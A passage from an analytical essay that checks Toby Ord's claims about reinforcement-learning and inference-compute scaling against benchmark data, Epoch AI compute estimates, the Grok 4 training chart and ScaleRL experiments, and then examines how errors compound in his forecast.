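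In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), Ord used these data for a different purpose, to separate what RL adds at a fixed number of tokens from what longer answers add. This requires scores for the model before its reasoning training, but Anthropic has not identified that model. Ord assumed it was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, following Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI, who had made the same assumption in August 2025. Ho and Berg cited Anthropic's description of Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking as an "upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet".

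Ord drew a straight line through the Claude 3.7 results on a log-x chart and measured how far below it the older model fell.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal tokens | Gain from more tokens | Share from more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |

Ho and Berg credited reasoning training and extra thinking about equally. They counted the whole step from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7 without extended thinking as an effect of training, although they noted that the newer model already wrote two to three times as many tokens. Ord counted the effect of those extra tokens as inference.

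A line from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 with thinking would overstate the inference slope because it would include the gain from training. On GPQA Diamond, it would rise 14 points per order of magnitude instead of 8. On Mock AIME the difference is small, 30 points instead of 28.

The base model scored only 8% on Mock AIME, and Ord acknowledged that a straight line fits poorly at scores that low. The 4-point gain from training is therefore more doubtful than the slope at higher scores.

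### Where the curves flatten

Claude's two settings give a slope but can't show whether the line between them is curved. Studies that test more thinking-token budgets usually find a curve. The *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) gives scores on MMMU, a benchmark of questions with images, as the maximum number of thinking tokens doubles.

| Token limit | Score | Slope since the previous limit (points per order of magnitude) |
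|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 61.6% | |
| 2,048 | 67.7% | 20 |
| 4,096 | 72.3% | 15 |
| 8,192 | 75.2% | 10 |
| 16,384 | 76.0% | 3 |

Extrapolating from the first two results gives a score of about 86% at the last limit. The measured curve is flatter, possibly in part because the axis shows the token limit rather than the tokens used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write 64,000 thinking tokens on GPQA Diamond but averaged about 13,000 tokens in total. If most of Skywork's answers also finished early, the last doubling of the limit increased compute by much less than a factor of two.

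Starting the curve at 1,024 tokens is also misleading, because it makes thinking look more valuable than it is. With that limit, Skywork's model scored below the 68.9% it achieved with no thinking, presumably because the limit often cut its reasoning short.

Contest mathematics shows the same problem in a stronger form. When Muennighoff and colleagues enforced the token limits, the score rose from 3.3% at 1,024 tokens to 40% at an average of 6,330, a slope of 46 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. The slope is about 20 points if measured from the next result, 30% at 2,048 tokens. A slope of 30 is one of many that fall between these two values.

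They also tried to lengthen the reasoning of their main model, s1-32B. Whenever the model was about to stop, they suppressed the stop marker and added the word "Wait". Its AIME 2024 score rose from 50% to 57%, or two more questions out of 30, and flattened after they had done this six times. Suppressing the marker too often could also send the model into repetitive loops.

Other researchers found that the score can fall when a model thinks longer. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested s1-32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 60 AIME problems, with 32 budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. Accuracy peaked at 12,000 tokens, then declined. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) set a minimum thinking length, again by adding "Wait", and found that accuracy fell as the minimum rose on AIME 2024 and two other mathematics tests.

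These declines don't contradict OpenAI's panel. A model that has finished a correct solution may spoil it if forced to continue, whereas OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length. The training method can also move the plateau. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) sampled 128 answers to each of the 30 problems on AIME 2025. Results from ordinary long reasoning levelled off, but a method called Delethink, with budgets of up to 128,000 tokens, made several rarely solved problems reliably solvable, while other problems did not improve. A smoothly rising average can therefore hide large gains on a few questions and none on the rest.

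### ARC Prize's cost charts

After its first o3 test, ARC Prize began requiring every reported result to include efficiency. It now plots models from many companies on one axis, labelled in dollars per task. On its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, lines connect results for the same model at different reasoning levels. ARC Prize describes these lines as "typically showing asymptotic behavior", meaning that they flatten as thinking time increases.

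In 2025, ARC Prize tested the released o3 and the smaller o4-mini at low and medium reasoning effort on two versions of its puzzles. It also tried high effort, but the models failed to respond or timed out too often for a reliable score.

| Change from low to medium effort | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 score | 41% to 53% | 21% to 42% |
| ARC-AGI-2 score | 1.9% to 2.9% | 1.6% to 2.3% |
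| Cost per ARC-AGI-2 task | $1.22 to $2.52 | $0.05 to $0.23 |

On the harder ARC-AGI-2, scores rise by about 3 points for o3 and 1 point for o4-mini with each tenfold increase in cost. Both models are on the flat lower part of the curve. If moving from low to medium effort multiplied costs by the same factor on ARC-AGI-1 as on ARC-AGI-2, the ARC-AGI-1 slopes would be about 38 points for o3 and 32 for o4-mini, similar to the o1 panel. These figures are rough because each is based on two results less than a factor of ten apart in cost. Also, o3 at medium effort returned only 93 of 100 ARC-AGI-1 answers, and ARC Prize counted the missing seven as wrong.

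The preview version of o3 had a much lower slope on ARC-AGI-1, but that slope isn't comparable because the test started near the top of the curve and varied the number of attempts.

Drawing a line through different models can mislead even when the axis is labelled. The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* reports that GPT-5 scored 9.9% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.73 per task. A line from there to o3 at medium effort would slope downwards, as if spending more made models worse. Similarly, in Epoch AI's token data, o1-preview scored 31% on Mock AIME and o1-mini scored 47%, although both averaged a little over 8,000 tokens. The table includes the full o1 at only one setting per benchmark, which isn't enough to calculate its slope.

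### Tasks outside contest mathematics

In *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues at Microsoft compared nine models on eight kinds of task. They found that DeepSeek-R1 used at least five times as many tokens as Claude 3.7 Sonnet on AIME 2025 for almost the same accuracy. They also gave GPT-4o, which has no reasoning training, up to 256 attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. On AIME 2025, its score rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts.

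The researchers repeated the test on the travelling salesman problem, where a model must find the shortest route through a set of points. GPT-4o improved from 42% to 95% on 100 easy cases but barely improved on 100 hard ones. The model, task and method stayed the same, so the difference came from the difficulty of the cases alone.

These scores also depend on a perfect checker that knows the right answer, which users rarely have. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) uses a more realistic limit, the 50 submissions per problem allowed at the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b wrote candidate programs, and the system grouped those that behaved alike and had the model compare them in pairs to choose which to submit. Increasing the number of candidates per subtask from 50 to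 5,000 raised the score from 332 to 447 out of 600.

Using 100 times as many candidates raised the score by 19% of the available points, about a third of the gain that would be expected from the o1 panel. The selection method mattered even more than the number of candidates. When the researchers submitted programs at random from the same 5,000 candidates, they scored only 300.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has run some of the widest tests on multi-step tasks. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, with five attempts per task in each of two feedback conditions. They measured how much the average score rose when the inference budget was larger than published tests typically use. The last column gives each gain as a slope.

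| Benchmark | Token budget | Gain (points) | Points per order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks in a terminal) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
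| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench scores rose little because the budget grew by only 37%. Their gain per order of magnitude of budget was almost as large as FrontierMath's. HealthBench scores hardly changed over nearly three orders of magnitude, so that curve really is flat.

Individual models differed widely from these averages. The FrontierMath gain has a stated spread of plus or minus 11 points and was measured on only 12 problems. Newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets, so a slope measured on o1 may not apply to its successors.

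The scoring also makes these curves look better than an ordinary user's results would. Models could submit up to 999 answers, and McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved once one was correct. A curve built this way can't fall, even if the model later replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. When they scored only the first or last submission, results dropped on most benchmarks. In half of the runs, the model also learned whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with that feedback and 8.3 without it.

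To find out whether a curve is still rising, McFadyen and colleagues calculated the slope over the last doubling of the budget:

slope at the limit = (score at the full budget − score at half the budget) ÷ log₁₀(2)

A gain of less than 1 point per order of magnitude counted as a plateau. By this standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench, but all six had levelled off on HealthBench within the typical budget. Readers can apply the same test to any curve with two results a factor of two apart.

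Some of the longest straight-line trends come from cybersecurity. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points, up to 50 million tokens, though older models gained less. AISI also tested models on simulated networks that take many steps to break into. Performance again rose in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, with no plateau up to 100 million tokens. AISI cautioned that results from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, suggest such scaling may not hold for all software tasks.

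AISI's *More compute, more capability* offers a reason for the smooth rise. Across 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, the tokens needed for a solution grew roughly in line with the time a skilled person would need. Larger budgets therefore bring longer tasks within reach. A benchmark's score will rise slowly and steadily if its tasks are spread evenly over a wide range of lengths, but steeply if they are similar in length, because many will come within reach at about the same budget. This could partly explain why AIME, with 15 questions written for one contest, has a steeper slope than a collection of tasks that take from minutes to days.

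### How well "20% to 80% for 100 times" holds

The claim holds approximately for reasoning models on contest mathematics, as long as the extra compute goes into longer reasoning and the score is not near a plateau. Extending the line fitted to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's Mock AIME results over the full climb gives about 130 times as many tokens. Fitting an S-curve instead gives about 170 times as many on Mock AIME and 150 times on MATH level 5. None of these data cover the whole climb. Claude's Mock AIME results run from 22% to 58%, so the upper third of the climb is an extrapolation, and in experiments on AIME itself, smaller models plateaued well below 80%.

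The claim doesn't apply to all AI tasks. At the measured slopes, 100 times more compute added roughly 12 to 24 points on expert mathematics, expert knowledge and programming contests, but almost nothing on medical conversations. Ho and Berg found essentially no benefit from reasoning on about 10% of the benchmarks they examined, and very little on creative writing or guessing where a photograph was taken.

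The Mock AIME result is an independent check on the span of the o1 chart's inference axis. The chart's 60-point rise would have a slope of 60 points per order of magnitude if the axis covered one order of magnitude, 30 if it covered two, and 20 if it covered three. Claude's slope on Mock AIME was 28, which fits a span of two best. That result comes from another company's model and a different set of problems, so it makes OpenAI's panel plausible but doesn't measure its axis.

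These measurements don't test the RL panel, because changing a model's token budget doesn't change its training. Ord's exponent ratio depends on both slopes, so if the RL slope is wrong, the 10,000-fold estimate is wrong even if the inference slope is exactly right. Ord's 4-point gain on Mock AIME at equal tokens does come from training, but Anthropic has not published how much RL compute produced it, so readers can't convert it into a slope. Ord points out that comparing more public models wouldn't solve this problem, because each new release also includes improvements unrelated to RL.

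## Testing the training curve and its absolute size

An outsider rerunning the RL panel of the o1 chart would need the model OpenAI started from, the training problems, the scoring method and the training settings, all of which OpenAI has kept private. Money is a smaller obstacle. Epoch AI estimated that RL for DeepSeek-R1, whose benchmark scores are close to o1's, cost about $1 million, which a well-funded research group could afford.

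Outsiders can still estimate how much RL compute other reasoning models used, compare RL with pretraining where a company has shown both, and measure training curves on open models.

### Estimating RL compute from tokens and GPU-hours

Epoch AI's estimate for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning is the easiest to reproduce. Microsoft reported 90 training steps, with 64 problems per step and 8 answers per problem. Epoch AI assumed an average answer of 10,000 tokens:

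90 × 64 × 8 × 10,000 ≈ 460 million tokens

The model has 14 billion parameters. Multiplying by 6 FLOP per parameter and token gives the compute:

6 × 14 billion × 460 million ≈ 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

The weakest input is the answer length, which Epoch AI took from the visual midpoint of a graph in Microsoft's report. If the true average was 20,000 tokens, the total would be 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, still below Epoch AI's upper limit of 10²⁰. The factor of 6 covers updating the model but not generating the answers. Generating them takes another 2 FLOP per parameter per token, which would raise the original estimate to about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

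For Llama-Nemotron Ultra, Nvidia published the time its chips spent on RL, 140,000 hours on H100 GPUs. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, and Epoch AI assumed that Nvidia achieved 30% of that:

140,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 ≈ 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP

The 30% figure comes from large training runs in general, and Epoch AI noted that RL could differ. At 10%, the total would be 5 × 10²². Nvidia also generated the answers at 8-bit precision, at which the chip is twice as fast. If the whole run reached 30% of the 8-bit speed, the total would be 3 × 10²³. An estimate from GPU-hours can therefore be several times too high or too low even when the hours are exact.

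Ege Erdil of Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek-R1 generated about 2 trillion tokens during RL and used 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 20% of the compute used to pretrain its base model. R1 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token. Generating a token and training on it takes 8 FLOP per parameter used. For 2 trillion tokens, that comes to 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, which matches his figure.

Numbers that DeepSeek later disclosed suggest this estimate was too high. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* cites DeepSeek's 2025 article in *Nature* for a figure of 100,000 H800 GPU-hours for R1-Zero, a sister model that DeepSeek trained with RL directly on the same base model. The H800 does arithmetic about as fast as the H100, so if the run used 30% of the chip's maximum speed, it took 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Reaching the estimated 6 × 10²³ FLOP in that time would have required 167% of the chip's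 16-bit maximum. The estimate was for R1, which had its own RL stage, but that stage would have had to be several times longer than R1-Zero's to justify it.

| Model | Basis of the estimate | RL compute (FLOP) | Compared with pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Estimated tokens | 6 × 10²³ | About 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Disclosed GPU-hours, at 30% of maximum speed | 1.1 × 10²³ | 3.75% |
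| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Disclosed GPU-hours, at 30% of maximum speed | 1.5 × 10²³ | Under 1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Steps, problems and estimated answer length | 4 × 10¹⁹ | Under 0.01% |

The 3.75% for R1-Zero appears to be a share of GPU-hours. It implies about 2.7 million hours of pretraining. If DeepSeek's chips ran less efficiently during RL, the share of FLOP was smaller.

### Why o1's scores don't reveal its compute

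All of these models score well on reasoning benchmarks, yet their RL compute differs by a factor of at least 2,700, or 15,000 using the older R1 figure. An estimate of o1's RL compute based on its AIME score could therefore be wrong by three or four orders of magnitude.

Much of the spread comes from fine-tuning on other models' reasoning. Before RL, Nvidia trained Llama-Nemotron on examples from DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on examples from o3-mini. OpenAI had no stronger reasoning model to copy when it built o1, so R1 is a better comparison for o1 than Phi-4-reasoning is. Epoch AI still found reasons why o1 could have used more or less compute than R1. It thought o1 was probably the larger model, because o1 cost much more to run, and a larger model needs more compute per token. DeepSeek may have trained more efficiently because it had fewer chips, or OpenAI may have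 done so because it had reportedly worked on reasoning models since 2023.

The only hint from an industry insider is in dollars. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that spending $1 million on RL instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were moving towards hundreds of millions. Epoch AI converted the larger sums to compute using the training figures for R1's base model, DeepSeek-V3, which took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about $6 million. At the same rate, $1 million buys 5 × 10²³ FLOP, and hundreds of millions buy more than 10²⁶. Amodei did not tie his figures to any model, and he could only guess at OpenAI's spending.

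Epoch AI concluded that o1, and most likely o3, used less RL compute than the largest training runs used in total, which was above 10²⁶ FLOP. It also concluded that both could have used more than the roughly 10²³ FLOP of the open models. That leaves a range of about three orders of magnitude. This is uncertainty in *a* in the position formula for a log axis, so it affects how much compute a step along OpenAI's line represents, but not the line's slope. If o1 used 10²³ FLOP on RL, the tenfold increase to o3 added 9 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 2% of an outside estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for o1's training. If o1 used 10²⁴ FLOP, the increase was 24% of that estimate.

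### Epoch AI's model database

Epoch AI also keeps a database of training compute, which many analysts use to add a scale to charts like OpenAI's. Each estimate in its table of the largest models has a confidence label. These entries show what the labels can be based on.

| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Label | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-pro | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | High-precision | Parameter count and dataset size |
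| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision | Anthropic's comments that training cost "a few tens of millions" of dollars |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | Comparison with the likely compute of other models |

Epoch AI used a phrase about money to estimate a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its central estimate is close to the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale. The range for Claude Opus 4 is narrower, from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, even though its label is weaker. The labels seem to reflect the kind of evidence more than the width of the range, so the range itself is a better guide to the error margin.

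The three entries give total training compute without separating RL from pretraining, so they can't supply the missing value on an RL axis. The database also covers only publicly announced, notable models whose compute Epoch AI can estimate, which leaves out companies that disclose too little.

That gap has probably grown. In a July 2026 summary, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, which xAI had released a year earlier, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI also estimated that training compute for frontier language models was growing roughly fivefold a year. Companies have probably trained larger models since Grok 4 without revealing enough to estimate their compute.

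Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of ten items running to 3 December 2026, includes a test of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models at the top of Epoch's capability index. None of the items estimates the RL compute of either model, and neither appears to have a public estimate elsewhere. One item puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, but it doesn't separate RL from everything else the company runs.

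Even for Grok 4, Epoch AI warned that its FLOP and GPU-hour figures rest largely on xAI's public statements, "which are often vague". It calculated 246 million H100-hours and a cost of $490 million from what it knew about Grok 3 and assumptions about how far xAI had scaled up. The FLOP and GPU-hour totals are consistent only if the chips ran at about 56% of their maximum 16-bit speed, well above the 30% to 40% that Epoch AI considers typical of large training runs. Some of the work may have used faster 8-bit arithmetic, or one of the totals may be off by nearly a factor of two.

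### What the Grok 4 bars show

When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a bar chart of training compute for recent Grok models, with pretraining in white and RL in orange. The bars have no numbers. Ord took the chart to suggest that RL compute had reached the level of pretraining compute.

A reader can work out the ratio between two amounts of compute from unnumbered bars if the axis is linear, it starts at zero and the designer drew the bars to scale. The length of each bar is then b·C, where C is the compute and b is the length for one unit of compute, so b cancels when the reader divides one length by another. A log axis is harder to read because the reader has to find its scale first.

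Stacked bars can mislead when the axis doesn't start at zero. Suppose pretraining used 100 units of compute and RL used 50, with the RL bar stacked on top of the pretraining bar. If the axis started at 50, both visible bars would be 50 units long, and RL would seem to equal pretraining. A logarithmic axis would distort stacked bars even more. If the lower bar ran from 1 to 100 and the upper one from 100 to 10,000, they would be equally long, but the upper one would represent 99 times as much compute. Side-by-side bars with the same baseline are safer to compare, because bars of equal length represent equal amounts on any of these axes.

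A reader can check the scale against ratios that xAI gave in words. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that the company said it had used ten times as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. If the bars are to scale, Grok 4's orange bar should be ten times as long as Grok 3's.

The chart alone may prove only that xAI used more RL than before, since it has no numbers and could be a sketch. But xAI's written announcement, *Grok 4* (2025), also describes RL "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. The cluster could have handled this, since half of Epoch AI's 246 million GPU-hours would take about 26 days on that many GPUs. The announcement makes it more plausible that RL and pretraining used roughly equal compute, although it comes from the same company as the chart and gives no absolute figures.

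It is also unclear how xAI measured compute. Generating answers uses less of a GPU's arithmetic capacity than pretraining does, by a factor of three to five according to online estimates for Grok 4. If xAI meant equal GPU-hours, RL may have used only a fifth to a third as many FLOP as pretraining. xAI also says in the announcement that new infrastructure and algorithms made training six times more compute-efficient. If the orange bar includes that improvement, the actual RL compute would be a sixth of what the bar shows.

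Other launch claims fit the bars poorly. R&D World reported that Elon Musk described a tenfold increase in training from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and another from Grok 3 to Grok 4. Suppose both Grok 3 and Grok 4 had 100 units of pretraining, and RL rose from 10 units to 100. Total compute would then rise from 110 units to 200, less than twofold, so the second tenfold increase would fit RL but not the total. Epoch AI's estimates also imply a less than fivefold increase in the total, from more than 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 3 to about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4.

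The ratio of RL to pretraining matters because, as in Ord's example of a 5.5-fold increase, it determines what more RL costs. If r is RL compute divided by pretraining compute, ten times more RL multiplies total training compute by:

(1 + 10r) ÷ (1 + r)

| RL compared with pretraining (r) | Effect of ten times more RL on total training compute |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times |
| 3.75% (R1-Zero) | 1.3 times |
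| 20% | 2.5 times |
| 50% | 4 times |
| 100% (Grok 4, if the bars are right) | 5.5 times |
| 1,000% | 9.2 times |

Ord's figure of 5.5 requires r to be 1. The multiplier would be 4 if RL was half the size of pretraining and 7 if it was twice the size. Errors that large don't undermine the argument that RL is no longer cheap. If RL used a fifth as many FLOP as pretraining but the same number of GPU-hours, the multiplier would be 2.5 in FLOP and 5.5 in GPU-hours, which are closer to what a company pays for. Ord did not think that RL had quite matched pretraining at OpenAI, Google or Anthropic by November 2025, so the last rows may have applied only to xAI at that point.

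The Grok 4 announcement also plots accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam over the course of training, but one axis is labelled only "Compute", with no values, so readers can't calculate a slope.

### ScaleRL and the slope of open RL curves

In its February 2026 reply to Ord, Epoch AI argued that a better algorithm can make an RL curve much steeper. It pointed to a figure in which the curve for a method it called "Scaled RL" was more than twice as steep as the curve for GRPO. The figure it describes matches one in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, who call their method ScaleRL. GRPO, the method DeepSeek used, has the model write a group of answers to each problem and favours those that score above the group's average. ScaleRL combines existing techniques from several developers.

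If the training curve were twice as steep, Ord's estimate of a 10,000-fold increase in compute would fall to 100-fold, the same as for inference. Doubling the slope halves the number of orders of magnitude needed for a given rise, so the new compute ratio is the square root of the old one.

Khatri and colleagues ran most of their experiments on a model with 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on examples of reasoning, then trained it with RL on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, holding back 1,000 for testing. Every 100 steps, the model answered each test problem 16 times. By the rule used earlier for AIME, randomness in the model's answers adds about 0.3 percentage points of error to each score, so these curves are far less noisy than one based on 30 questions could be.

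They fitted an S-curve with an adjustable ceiling:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of test problems solved after RL compute C, R₀ is the share at the start, and A is the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B controls the steepness. Under this formula, going from 20% to 80% of the eventual gain takes 16^(1/B) times as much compute. The last column gives this multiple for some of the published fits.

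| Run | Ceiling (A) | Half of the gain (M, GPU-hours) | B | Compute increase from 20% to 80% of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL | 61.0% | 2,542 | 1.92 | 4.2-fold |
| Longer answers | 64.5% | 11,272 | 1.89 | 4.3-fold |
| Larger batches | 64.5% | 10,909 | 1.70 | 5.1-fold |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 71.0% | 4,242 | 1.65 | 5.4-fold |
| Mathematics and code, mathematics score | 59.5% | 2,896 | 2.05 | 3.9-fold |
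| Mathematics and code, code score | 61.5% | 1,675 | 1.09 | 13-fold |

The last two rows come from the same run. The model needed a 3.9-fold increase to make the middle part of its gain in mathematics and a 13-fold increase in code, so even a perfectly measured AIME slope would not apply to programming.

These curves also complete most of their gain within about one order of magnitude of compute, while the line on OpenAI's o3 chart rises over four. The comparison is loose, because going from 20% to 80% of a gain is a smaller increase than going from a score of 20% to a score of 80%. Still, Khatri and colleagues kept the model and the problems fixed and added compute by going through the same problems again. OpenAI may have kept its line rising by adding harder problems or allowing longer answers, in which case its chart would show the combined effect of several changes.

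Part of ScaleRL's advantage over GRPO may come from remaining stable. The GRPO run became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, when too many of its answers ran past the length limit. There is also no evidence that OpenAI's early method behaved like GRPO. If OpenAI already had something closer to ScaleRL in 2024, it could no longer have gained a doubling.

Within the ScaleRL recipe, individual choices made less difference. Replacing its loss function, the formula that turns scores into adjustments, with the one from a rival method, DAPO, lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77. The effects of other details depended on the setting. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in an early version of the recipe, but made little difference for the 8-billion-parameter model once the other improvements were in place. Outsiders can't learn about choices like these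 from a launch chart.

Epoch AI cautioned that the experiments used much less compute than o1 and o3. The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200s, including 100,000 for the longest run. If the chips ran at 30% of their maximum 16-bit speed, that run used about 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP, more than the same calculation gives for R1-Zero. But GRPO failed at 6,000 GPU-hours, or only about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, so the evidence for a twofold difference in slope comes from a much smaller scale than the longest run.

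### Extending an RL curve

The study is also one of the best tests of whether the early part of an RL training curve can be used to predict the rest. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to data from the longest run up to 50,000 GPU-hours and predicted a ceiling of 64.5%. The run levelled off near 65%. For the larger model, they used data up to 16,000 GPU-hours and correctly predicted the curve up to 45,000.

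The predicted ceiling depended heavily on the choice of formula. A power law, the kind of curve researchers usually fit to pretraining, predicted a ceiling of 100% from the same 50,000 hours. When Khatri and colleagues left out the first 5,000 hours, the power law's prediction fell to 74%, while the S-curve still gave 64.5%. They also excluded roughly the first 1,500 hours from most fits, because scores rose quickly at first and only later followed the S-curve. The leftmost dots on a company's chart could come from a similar early phase, so a reader who includes them may get the wrong slope.

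These successful predictions extended the curves by a factor of two or three. Reading Ord's full climb from the o1 panel requires extending the panel's curve about sevenfold at the top alone.

Repeating a run gives some idea of the remaining error. Across three identical ScaleRL runs, the ceiling varied by at most 1.5 points. Khatri and colleagues found it hard to put an error margin on B, the quantity closest to the slope. For the longest run, B ranged from 1.56 to 1.70 depending on which part of the curve they fitted.

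### Studies from 2026

Later work has mostly asked how developers should divide RL compute. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used about 120,000 hours on H200 GPUs to train three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They measured compute as the number of answers the model writes:

C = problems per step × answers per problem × steps

Scores rose quickly and then levelled off with few answers per problem, but rose more slowly and for longer with many. The best number of answers per problem grew with the compute budget up to a limit. In one set of tests, 2,048 answers per problem did no better than 512.

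The best settings depend on the budget, so snapshots of a single long run can make a slope look too steep. Cheng, Xie and colleagues avoided this by combining many runs, but they kept only results that beat every earlier one. A curve made this way can't fall, so its smoothness is weak evidence of how reliably an ordinary run improves.

*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) holds total compute roughly constant and varies how much goes to model size, search, learning and feedback. It counts the compute used to score answers, which can be substantial when another model acts as the judge. A company's "RL compute" may or may not include this. As with experiments, leaving it out would distort the compute ratios only if its share of the total changed, for example after a switch to a judge that uses more compute.

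The longest successful extrapolations come from games. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents at Google DeepMind to play Starpilot and Craftax. They fitted curves to small runs and tested them on runs with 10 and 100 times more compute. Average game scores did not extrapolate well, so they ranked the agents with Elo ratings, the system used for chess players, based on their results on the same game levels. Elo rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, gaining about 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for each tenfold increase in compute. On the usual Elo scale, an agent trained with ten times the compute of another would beat it about 80% of the time.

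This supports the idea that RL can improve predictably over two orders of magnitude, the range shown in the o1 panel. But the agents were small networks, the largest run used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the straight line appeared only after the change of measure. AIME accuracy is a raw score, like the average game score that did not extrapolate. Zheng and colleagues found that the best model size in Craftax did not always grow with compute, and argue against expecting scaling laws in every RL environment.

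None of these experiments measures Ord's exponent ratio, which requires an RL slope and an inference slope from the same model and test. A research group could get both by saving snapshots of an open model during RL and testing each at several token budgets. Comparing snapshots at a fixed budget would give the RL slope, and comparing budgets for a single snapshot would give the inference slope, with numbers on both axes. Repeating the experiment with GRPO and ScaleRL would show whether a ratio near 2 holds across training methods.

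## From a ratio to a forecast

Ord used the o1 chart to predict how much more RL could improve AI. The chart compares RL only with inference, so he took the comparison with pretraining from older studies.

### The chain to 1,000,000

According to Ord, OpenAI increased pretraining compute about 100-fold at each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4. Based on two earlier studies, he equated 100 times more training with roughly 1,000 times more inference, or three orders of magnitude. He himself estimated that RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain. An improvement like the one between successive GPT models would therefore take six orders of magnitude, or 1,000,000 times, more RL compute. He called the comparison "an educated guess".

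By November 2025, Ord estimated, companies had increased RL compute about 1,000,000-fold while at most doubling the total cost of training, because RL had begun as a tiny part of it. By his figures, all of that RL produced about one GPT-sized jump. Once RL compute matches pretraining compute, as it may have in Grok 4, another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost of training by almost as much. xAI would have to replace each of its 200,000 GPUs with five new data centres the size of its current one, and the training run would use five years of the world's electricity.

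Ord concluded that cheap RL scaling was nearly over. In his October essay, he expected one more jump in reasoning ability from a further tenfold increase in RL. In the November revision, he allowed "another jump or two" from a 10-fold or 100-fold increase. He had closed the essay by saying that companies "may have lost" the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence, and he softened this to "may be losing" in the revision.

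### How the error grows

The whole chain fits into one formula:

RL increase = 10^(n × t × e)

Here n is the size of the pretraining jump in orders of magnitude, t is the number of orders of magnitude of inference that match one of training, and e is the exponent ratio between RL and inference. Ord uses n = 2, t = 1.5 and e = 2, which multiply to 6.

Errors grow quickly because all three numbers are in the exponent. If the true values of t and e were both 10% higher, the answer would be 18 million instead of one million. If both were 10% lower, it would be 72,000.

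The table combines four exponent ratios with three exchange rates between training and inference. The ratios 1.21, 1.82 and 2.73 come from different assumptions about the spans of the o1 panels, and 2 is Ord's rounded figure.

| Exponent ratio | If 100× training = 100× inference | If 100× training = 225× inference | If 100× training = 1,000× inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.21 | 270 | 710 | 4,300 |
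| 1.82 | 4,300 | 19,000 | 285,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 51,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2.73 | 285,000 | 2.6 million | 150 million |

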